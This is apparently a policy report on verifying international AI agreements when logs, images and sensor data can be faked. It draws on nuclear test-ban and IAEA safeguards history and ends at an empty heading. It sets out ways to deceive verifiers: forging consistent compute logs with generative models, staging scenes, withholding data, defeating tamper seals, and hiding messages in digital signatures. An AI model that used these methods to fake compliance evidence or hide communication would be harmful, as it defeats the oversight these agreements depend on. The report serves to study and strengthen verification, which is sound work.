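# Verifying international AI agreements when sensor and document evidence can be synthesized

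## What a verifier has to establish, and four ways to deceive it

In arms control, verification means finding out whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have done this for nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, using satellites, inspectors, sensors and documents. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need similar verification, and much of the evidence would be digital: logs, camera images, sensor readings and company records. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and data on request, can now make convincing fakes of all of these cheaply. The *inspected party* is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the state or body that checks it.

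A verifier mostly has to check chips. Developers train a large AI model in a data centre, a building that holds thousands of specialised processors. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using enormous amounts of data. Similar buildings then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations they take. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly seven million hours to do that much work, and 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

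Verification is conceivable only because a cluster of thousands of chips is a large physical object. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts AI computing with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and places frontier computing between the easy and hard cases for verification. From outside the building, a forbidden job and a permitted one can still look much the same.

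There seems to be no agreement yet that limits AI computing or models and lets one state check another. The closest, as of early December 2026, are understandings between the United States and China. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents; the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both official statements do not mention checking. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. Britain hopes to conclude a broader text, the "Manchester Compact", during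 its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The checks on developers come nearest to verification, but they involve experts examining how companies manage risk, and the announcement does not provide for one state to inspect another's data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

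The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* calls the inability to check compliance the major obstacle to an agreement on the pace of AI development, since a signatory that cannot check has reason to assume that others are cheating and to cheat too. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools are not ready. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart.

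### What states might promise, and what would count as evidence

The simplest promise to state is a cap on the FLOP used in any training run, but it is harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests some of the entries, perhaps by rerunning those jobs in a facility both sides trust. The inspected party then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Over 30 days, a site with 50,000 chips of the speed above has to account for 36 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs seven million. The register therefore has to explain about four-fifths of the site's capacity credibly before the verifier can rule out such a run.

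Electricity use is a second line of evidence. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of power consumption help distinguish training from other computing. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult against a state trying to disguise its work. They saw more promise in physically restricting chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text answers but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run across many groups requires.

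Under a second kind of commitment, each state would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declared inventory and install cameras to check that none leave. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit chip factories and estimate the most chips each could have made from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Customs records help track chips that cross borders. Chips that report their own location would spare the inspected party some visits, but they would need better protection against tampering than chips have now.

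States might also promise to run only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the aim as showing that monitored chips do nothing except inference from permitted models. The verifier could rerun a sample of recorded requests on the permitted model and check whether the answers match. It would also need evidence that the deployed model is the one evaluators examined, because an inspected party could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy another. Lui notes that such checks could support a general pause on training, whereas verifying limits on training is harder but would allow some training to continue.

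The promise to have no hidden data centres differs from the others because no record from the inspected party can establish that it is being kept. A state could provide complete and truthful files on every declared site and still evade a cap on training by moving the work to an undeclared one. The evidence has to come instead from infrared satellite images, electricity-grid data, chip imports, payments and informants. Some of this falls under what arms controllers call national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state uses without the other side's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart thought it more reliable to follow chips from the factory onwards than to search for secret buildings, partly because advances in distributed training will let many modest sites work as one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats undeclared facilities,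 or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for any agreement. Technical proposals often set the problem aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, offers evidence about what declared clusters do but does not cover undeclared ones.

On-site inspection is the main method a verifier could use now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, though they stressed that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, gave a somewhat more hopeful assessment, concluding that verifying rules for data centres appeared possible "within a few years" given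 serious effort.

### Four deceptions

Suppose a state has accepted a cap on training, and the operator of a 20,000-chip data centre there has secretly broken the cap and expects questions. The operator could mislead the verifier in four broad ways.

- **Fabrication** is making a record of something that never happened. The operator writes three weeks of log entries for customer-service jobs that nobody ran, to fill the hours the chips spent on the forbidden training.
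- **Alteration** is changing a genuine record after the event. The log of the training run is real, but the operator edits the number of chips from 8,000 to 800.
- **Staging** leaves the records alone and arranges the physical scene, so that an honest sensor or inspector records something misleading. Builders put a false wall in front of a row of undeclared racks, and the inspector's camera takes an accurate photograph of a smaller hall.
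- **Withholding** is destroying evidence, switching off its source or refusing to hand it over. The operator reports that a cooling failure ruined the log server, and nine days are missing.

Wasil and colleagues listed ways to evade each of the ten verification methods in their survey, and few of these involve false records. Doctored logs and spoofed chip locations clearly do. Most of the others hide things, for example by putting a data centre underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or finishing the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. The buried data centre is a case of what this report calls staging, because the satellite's infrared camera works correctly but records cool ground.

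Generative AI makes fabrication and alteration easier by reducing the skilled labour that used to make them expensive. A false log has to agree with the electricity bill, the maintenance schedule, the staff e-mails and the invoices. People had to write all of these and keep them consistent, and each person involved was a possible informer. A model can draft the whole set and check it for contradictions, so the forgery takes fewer hours of work and, perhaps more importantly, fewer people know about it, which also weakens whistleblowing as a safeguard.

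Staging a scene still takes physical work. Generative AI can help plan it or find a camera's blind spots, but somebody has to build the false wall and move the racks, and a lorry leaving at night is visible to a satellite whatever the paperwork shows. Withholding evidence already took almost no effort, and generative AI changes it only indirectly. Previously, if an operator destroyed nine days of logs, inspectors would have asked about the gap. Now the operator can fill it with invented logs.

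### Looking real, and being bound to a source and a time

A record looks real if an expert finds nothing wrong with it. Separately, it is bound to a source and a time if there is some reason, other than its appearance, to believe that a particular device or person produced it at a particular moment. As generative models improve, looking real steadily loses value as evidence, but binding is little affected because it rests on secret keys, dated deliveries and physics. Three tools provide most of this binding.

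The first is the hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Every evening the operator computes the hash of that day's log, mixing in a random number so that the verifier cannot use the hash to test guesses about the contents. The operator hands over only the hash and keeps the log. Months later the verifier asks for the log of 3 March and its random number, repeats the computation and compares the result with the string received in March. If the two differ, the operator has changed something.

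This protects against later alteration, but it doesn't help if the log was already false on the evening of 3 March. Even then, a liar has to settle on the lie before knowing which days the verifier will ask about or what a satellite or an informer will reveal in April.

A digital signature ties a record to a key. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching secret key produced that code for exactly that record. A camera that holds its own secret key can sign each image as it takes it. But if the operator's staff can copy the key out of the camera, they can sign a synthetic image just as well. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness as the main security issue for chips that report their own location. Verifiers can also protect such devices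 physically, for example with seals that show whether somebody has opened the casing. A signature doesn't protect against staging, because the camera will sign a picture of a false wall as it would any other image.

The third tool is the challenge, a demand that the inspected party could not have predicted. Unlike the other two, it can establish the earliest time a record could have been completed. For example, a record that contains a random number the verifier chose this morning cannot have been complete before this morning. A hash held by the verifier proves that the record existed by a certain date, so using both establishes the period in which the record was completed.

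A verifier could once test an operator by asking for a photograph of rack 14 beside a card showing that day's random number, but an image model can now add the card. Verifiers therefore need challenges that cannot be met with generated evidence. An inspector already in the building can ask for a particular door to be opened. For location, Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers around the world while the servers time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending its signal is at most 300 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer unless the chip's key has leaked and another device answers in its place.

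### Checking a random sample

No verifier can examine every record of a large data centre, and fortunately it does not have to. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier picks one at random. The chance that it picks a true one, and so learns nothing, is 1 − *f*. If it makes *n* independent picks, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one false record is whatever remains:

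**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding no false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the verifier detects the cheating about 95% of the time. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand. But if only one record in a thousand is false, 300 checks succeed about 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000.

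A cheater therefore wants *f* to be as small as possible, but a forbidden training run has a minimum size. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. The seven-million-hour run described earlier would use about 0.8% of them, so if each record covers an equal amount of chip time, *f* cannot fall much below 1%. A larger site or a lower cap would allow a smaller *f* and mean more work for the inspectors.

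One of the formula's two assumptions is that the inspected party cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. An operator who knows which 300 records the verifier will open needs to make only those 300 true, and one who can write a record after learning that it is on the list has an even greater advantage. The operator therefore hands over hashes of all the records before the verifier draws the sample.

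The other assumption is that a check always detects a false record, and synthetic evidence can make that assumption fail. If a check detects a false record only with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1%, 300 checks catch the cheat 78% of the time if *d* is one half, but only 26% of the time if *d* is one tenth. When an expert reads a log for signs of forgery, better forgeries lower *d*. Running the job again and comparing results can keep *d* high however convincing the log looks, provided the rerun itself is trustworthy.

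## Signed seismic data for the nuclear test ban

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they disagreed over, among other things, how many inspections to allow. Seismometers, which record ground movements, could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept; neither came from a seismologist, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out. The talks failed, and the treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests.

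Much of the decades-long argument concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state weakens the seismic signal by exploding a device inside a large enough underground cavity. The effect was real, but its value to a cheat depended on the geology, how difficult the construction was and what other traces the work would leave. According to Daley, opponents of a ban chose assumptions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of being caught. Van der Vink and Paine were harsher, writing that when the two governments renegotiated the checks for two testing treaties between 1982 and 1990, opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. A cap on AI training is open to the same dispute. In the sampling example above,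 300 checks catch a cheat 95% of the time, but no calculation can determine whether a 5% chance of missing one is tolerable.

### A seismometer that both sides must trust

A seismometer near a test site can record explosions too small for distant instruments, but it has to be on the inspected country's territory. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced this problem in the early 1970s while designing stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, worked on it for much of the next two decades. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, described the two sides as distrusting each other and "presumed deceitful". The Americans feared that the Soviets would replace the record of an explosion with one from a day without any, while the Soviets feared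 that American equipment in a borehole would transmit more than seismic data. Encrypting the whole transmission would have eased the American fear but worsened the Soviet one, so the Soviets had to be able to read the data without being able to forge them.

In 1972 the only available tool was a shared secret key. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes an arrangement in which the station sends its readings unencrypted, along with a short code computed from the readings and the key. The verifier holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. Anyone without the key who changes a reading has to guess the new code. If the code is 64 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

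The Soviets could read the data but could not check the code, which might have been a disguised message. The key would have let them check it, but would also have let them forge data. So Simmons and two colleagues decided to give them the key late. Once the Americans had received a block of data, they would release the key for that block and switch to a new key. The old key was then useless for forging, but the Soviets could use it to confirm that the code was what the rules required. With short blocks, the Soviets would have to trust the Americans for little longer than a two-way satellite transmission takes.

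No timetable could fix the remaining defect. Because the Americans held every key first, they could have invented the record of an explosion and computed a valid code for it. If they had taken their evidence to the United Nations, the delegates could not have told a genuine record from a fabricated one.

Public-key signatures, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, solve part of the problem. A sealed package in the borehole contains the secret key and erases it if anyone breaks in. The Soviets have the public key from the start, so they can briefly hold each message and check that it contains only the agreed data before letting it through, but they cannot sign anything themselves. Third parties can check the signatures too. However, the Americans installed the package and know its secret key, so a valid signature shows only that the record came from the package or from the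 Americans. That may be enough for a government deciding whether to leave a treaty, but it will not convince outsiders, because the accused state can reply that its accuser signed a fake.

Simmons proposed putting several signing devices in the same borehole. The United States builds one, the Soviet Union another and an arbiter, perhaps an international body, a third. Each device has a key that only its owner knows, and the data pass through all the devices. Nobody can produce a complete forgery without the help of every other party. The Soviets cannot disown an incriminating record by publishing their own key and saying that anyone could have used it, because the other two signatures remain valid. If the Soviets and the arbiter conspire, the Americans can still tell whether a record is genuine, but they can no longer prove it to others.

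### Messages hidden in signatures

The inspected party may be able to read every word of a message, but the signature attached to it is a long string of apparently meaningless digits. Simmons (1985) showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* how such a string can carry a hidden message. In the simplest version, the signing device secretly has two keys, and signatures from either one pass the same public check. The device uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The verifier knows both keys and can tell which one the device used, while the inspected party can see only that the signature is valid.

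Many practical schemes leave much more room, because they mix a fresh random number into every signature. Simmons examined one by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, which produces a signature in two parts. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the secret key is 7, the random number is 3 and the message is 11. The first part is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The second part is the number *y* that makes 7 × 10 + 3 × *y* leave a remainder of 11, the message, when divided by 22. Here *y* is 17.

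Now suppose that somebody chose the 3 as a message instead of picking it at random. The verifier knows the secret 7, sees the 11, the 10 and the 17, and can solve the same equation for the 3. The inspected party can confirm that the signature is valid, but with numbers of realistic size it has no practical way to recover the 3 or even tell that somebody chose it. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. The trick requires many valid signatures for the same message, so a scheme that allows only one would block it.

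This mattered in 1978, when the roles were reversed. Simmons (1998) recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* that the United States was considering a way for the Soviets to count Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module of Soviet design. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, which would have told the Soviets where to aim. The US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. The system was never built, apparently because of its cost. A reader of ScienceBlogs doubted that Simmons had remembered the missile programme correctly, but an error there would not affect the mathematics.

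### Deceptions that a signature cannot catch

By 1988, after nearly two decades, Simmons believed there was a "complete technical solution" to the problem. Simmons explicitly assumed that a working data-gathering system already existed and that the parties could deceive each other only by manipulating its data, for example by forging or altering a record or resending an old one.

Signing seismic data does not prevent a state from staging what the instrument measures. If a state explodes a device in a cavity, the ground at the borehole moves less, and the equipment accurately records and signs the weaker signal. Somebody could also shake the ground beside the instrument. Nor does signing prevent a state from withholding data, which it could do by cutting the power. Simmons's format included message numbers, so the verifier would know that something was missing, but not what it would have shown.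 OTA, the technology office that advised the US Congress, set a broader requirement in its review of seismic verification, which was that the network had to defeat any credible attempt to "evade or spoof" it.

### The test-ban network and the silent stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has more than 300 monitoring stations, according to the environmental group Bellona. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing the monitoring concepts before governments agreed on the treaty. The stations use seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and samplers that detect radioactive material. Each technology covers some of the others' gaps. For example, underwater coverage of the Arctic is limited, but *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that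 seismometers on land can pick up signals that pass from the sea into the ground.

The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended protecting the data with public-key signatures at all critical stations. A second Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), recommended signing the commands sent to stations as well as the data, protecting sensors against tampering, storing recent data on site and spreading control of the keys among several parties. It also warned that the data centre in Vienna might be a single point of failure, and that the system's designers had not yet agreed on whom they were guarding against.

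In the network that followed, unlike at Simmons's borehole, the host countries run the stations, and local operators generate the signing keys, as a CTBTO training notice from 2022 shows. Each secret key sits in a small hardware device at the station. Because the host's own staff look after the signer, the host has less reason to worry about hidden messages, but everyone else has more reason to worry about false data being fed into it. The network guards against false data with locked enclosures that send an alert when opened, and by comparing each station's data with data from other stations.

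In August 2019 the network faced a different problem when Russian stations stopped sending data. On 8 August an explosion during a rocket test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Two days later the two nearest radioactivity stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting, as Gordon (2019) reported in *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*. Russian officials spoke of "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. Bilibino and Zalesovo then stopped transmitting too, and DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* listed a fifth station, Peleduy. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, told DW that these were the stations in the path of air from the accident, which could indicate that somebody had switched them off deliberately. The cause was unclear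 at the time.

*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, considered whether the outages could be a coincidence. As a rough estimate, if each of Russia's seven radioactivity stations (DW's count; RFE/RL gives six) were out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least four would be down together about once in 5,000 observations. This makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it does not rule out a shared fault, such as a network problem. However, Dubna is in European Russia and Bilibino is in the far east, and their stations stopped on different days, which makes a shared fault less likely.

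The silence could not hide the explosion itself, because four international stations had already detected an event that coincided with it, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Data from the missing stations might have revealed the composition of the plume, and hence what had exploded. Some of that information emerged anyway. A scientist at the University of Vienna (2019) noted in a log on 26 August that fission isotopes, the products of splitting atoms, pointed to a reactor accident.

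Neighbouring stations are a strong check on large events because no state can stop a seismic wave at its border. They are a weaker check on a very small test, which perhaps only the nearest station would record. A host would also gain most from a station breakdown during such a test. The test-ban treaty was not in force in 2019, so the CTBTO could not send inspectors to find out whether a breakdown had hidden a test.

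### Synthetic waveforms

If the secret key is safe, a more realistic fake seismogram barely helps a forger, because it still lacks a valid signature. Realism was never the main obstacle anyway, since a cheat could have reused a real recording from a quiet day. To guard against this, Simmons's format put the date, time, station and message number inside the signed record.

Even if the signing key is safe, an operator can disconnect the seismometer from the signing device, plug in a computer, and have synthetic data signed with the genuine key. Generative models help with this because the false signal has to resemble that instrument's usual noise and respond plausibly to real earthquakes as they happen. The signal also has to agree with data from stations the operator does not control. Fast seismic waves travel roughly 8 kilometres a second, so a station 800 kilometres from an explosion records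 it after about 100 seconds and one 2,400 kilometres away after about 300. The operator can use software to calculate what every station should have recorded but cannot alter the records of foreign stations.

Gaps in transmission give a forger more time. RFE/RL reported that by 20 August 2019 the Peleduy and Bilibino stations were working again and "backfilling" their data. There is no evidence that anyone altered those records. But an operator who must send data within seconds has little chance to invent a consistent story, while one with a week's delay can first find out what other stations recorded. The on-site storage that Sandia recommended prevents losses, but a verifier should still give late data less weight unless it received hashes of them on time.

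### When the cryptography weakens

Everything above assumes that nobody can work out a secret key from the public one. Simmons distinguished provably secure schemes from computationally secure ones, which a forger could break in principle but only with an impossible amount of computing. The borehole design is only computationally secure.

Message authentication can be provably secure, and one of Simmons's small examples adapts easily to a test ban. Suppose a station can report only "quiet" or "explosion", and must add "high" or "low" to each report. Beforehand, the station and the verifier secretly toss a coin twice, first to set the correct ending for "quiet" and then to set the one for "explosion". A forger who intercepts "explosion, high" learns the second toss but nothing about the first, so an attempt to substitute "quiet" has an even chance of failing, however much computing power the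 forger has. Longer endings make the forger's odds much worse. But every message uses up fresh secret tosses, so a station that transmits all day would need an enormous supply.

Computational security can disappear quickly. Simmons's 1985 paper demonstrated hidden messages in two signature schemes, and a mathematician broke one of the schemes within a week of the conference talk. The problem was milder for the test-ban network, which adopted a signature standard in 1999. After researchers found weaknesses in that standard's hash function, SHA-1, the CTBTO added support for a newer signature method, ECDSA.

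AI has now made such revisions more urgent. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had reached a similar view, while confirming that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use. The joint statement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether ECDSA is one of them.

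The usual remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and they plan to move their own systems over by the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), the agency that sets those standards, remains confident in them. But a separate Anthropic result concerns the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found the attack far from practical because it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks. But the group expects the attack to improve and encourages users to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Simmons's borehole already allowed this because each party could choose its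 own algorithm. If every device used the same algorithm, a single discovery could defeat them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Replacing an algorithm in a monitoring station is awkward. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice of 2 December includes listing every public-key algorithm in use and deciding what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. A sealed sensor in a remote borehole may be such equipment, and opening it to change the algorithm looks much like tampering. AI chips with a signing method fixed at the factory would pose the same problem in far greater numbers.

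A broken signature algorithm also casts doubt on old evidence, because a forger could sign a new record and backdate it. Early delivery protects against this better than any signature. Test-ban data go to Vienna and then to member states in near real time. If several governments already hold copies of a record from 2019, someone who breaks its signature in 2027 still cannot change those copies.

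## Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

Unlike a seismic record, nuclear material cannot be copied and shared among governments. It stays in the inspected state's own buildings, and inspectors see it only occasionally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,380 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. Between visits, the agency relies on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken basis for believing that the material its inspectors last measured is still there and unchanged. This is like a chain of custody, except that the inspected state keeps the material throughout.

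### From one visit to the next

An inspector measures or counts the material, closes the container, threads a wire or optical fibre through the fastening and joins the ends with a seal. Opening the container then disturbs the loop or the seal. Before the seal is used, the agency records features that would be hard to reproduce, such as fine random marks in the metal. On a later visit, an inspector checks that the loop is whole and that the features match. The older metal seals went back to headquarters for this comparison. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes their gradual replacement by a type that inspectors can verify on the spot. It also describes a laser curtain, in use at five facilities in four states, that detects anything entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

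Cameras watch the rooms where sealed casks are kept. Each camera digitally signs its images before they leave its protected housing, which guards against altered images but not against staged scenes. Cameras and seals partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a camera may show somebody approaching a cask and the seal should show whether they opened it.

In 2023, apparently the latest year with worldwide totals for seals and cameras, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Its staff spent 14,302 days on 3,136 field verifications. More recently, the IAEA put the reliability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field instruments above 99.9%. The agency based that figure on breakdowns, so it would have counted a seal as working even if somebody had opened and reclosed it without leaving a trace.

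### How quickly testers defeated 244 seals

A seal is meant to show that somebody has been inside, so it does not have to be strong. To defeat a seal, somebody must open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, so that the next inspector finds nothing wrong. Tearing it off does not defeat it, because the inspector will notice.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent years trying to defeat seals. His paper *Research on Improving Cargo Security* gave results for 244 commercial and government designs, from simple mechanical devices to advanced electronic ones. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19% had some role in nuclear safeguards.

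| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of designs took much more time or money to defeat. Seal prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation. On the fitted line, an extra $100 in price was associated with about 27 more seconds of attack time. More advanced technology helped only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19.

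The main reply to these figures came from the same team. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often make it far more effective, but that users almost never made them. Johnston's explanation was that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people. An inspector who knows a seal's weaknesses, has handled defeated ones and looks for the most likely signs of tampering is much harder to fool than one who only glances at it. On this view, a cheap seal checked carefully may protect a container better than an expensive one checked in a hurry.

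It is unclear how far the 43-second figure applies to the IAEA. The tests are about 20 years old, and the agency has since begun replacing its main seal types. Many of the tested designs came from cargo shipping and similar trades, where nobody records the individual features of each seal or examines it in a laboratory. An intruder at a safeguarded site may also have to get past a camera, and inspectors later measure the material. The Los Alamos team was promoting more than 20 seal designs of its own, which gave it some reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

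In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported defeating at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world, again quickly and with simple tools. They also objected to treating treaty monitoring as an extension of ordinary security, in which a company owns the building it guards and expects a few thieves. Under a treaty, the possible cheat is a state that has enormous resources and owns the building, and the inspectors are outside most of the time. Sometimes inspectors are not allowed to touch the container and can only watch the facility's staff fit or remove the seal. The attackers in the Los Alamos tests had far less money and time than a state would.

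The team's own designs use an idea it called "anti-evidence". An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to remove it. An anti-evidence seal instead stores a secret from the start and erases it the moment somebody opens the container. The inspector then checks for the secret, which an intruder can neither restore nor copy into a counterfeit. One working prototype used less than $8 worth of parts. It also helps detect inspectors who skip a visit, because they have to report a number that they can learn only by going to look at the seal.

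An operator could fake a photograph of an intact seal, so a seal can support remote checks only if it can produce a response that depends on a secret, such as a signature on a number the verifier has just sent.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran accepted unusually close monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped applying those commitments in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings.

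In June 2022 the IAEA's governing board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The next day, news broke that Iran was removing cameras, 27 of them according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The cameras had covered centrifuge production, uranium mines and stores, among other places. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without them Iran could build new centrifuges and move them to unknown locations, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. He also said the agency needed its equipment back within about three to four weeks to give the parties to the nuclear deal the accuracy they required, World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported.

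That did not happen, and three years later the IAEA (2025) stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this continuity could not be restored.

Inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium until June 2025. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes that the agency aims to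 detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of such material, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month.

Seventeen months have now passed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could provide no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where some of the uranium had been stored, but not what the vehicles carried. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about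 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power station in the last quarter.

The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the gap in monitoring. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The gap does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, and two of the agency's member states caused part of it by bombing the sites. But the agency lacks the information regardless of who was at fault, and a treaty on AI would need to allow for a similar gap, since data centres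 are also plausible targets in a war.

### Why later records cannot fill the gap

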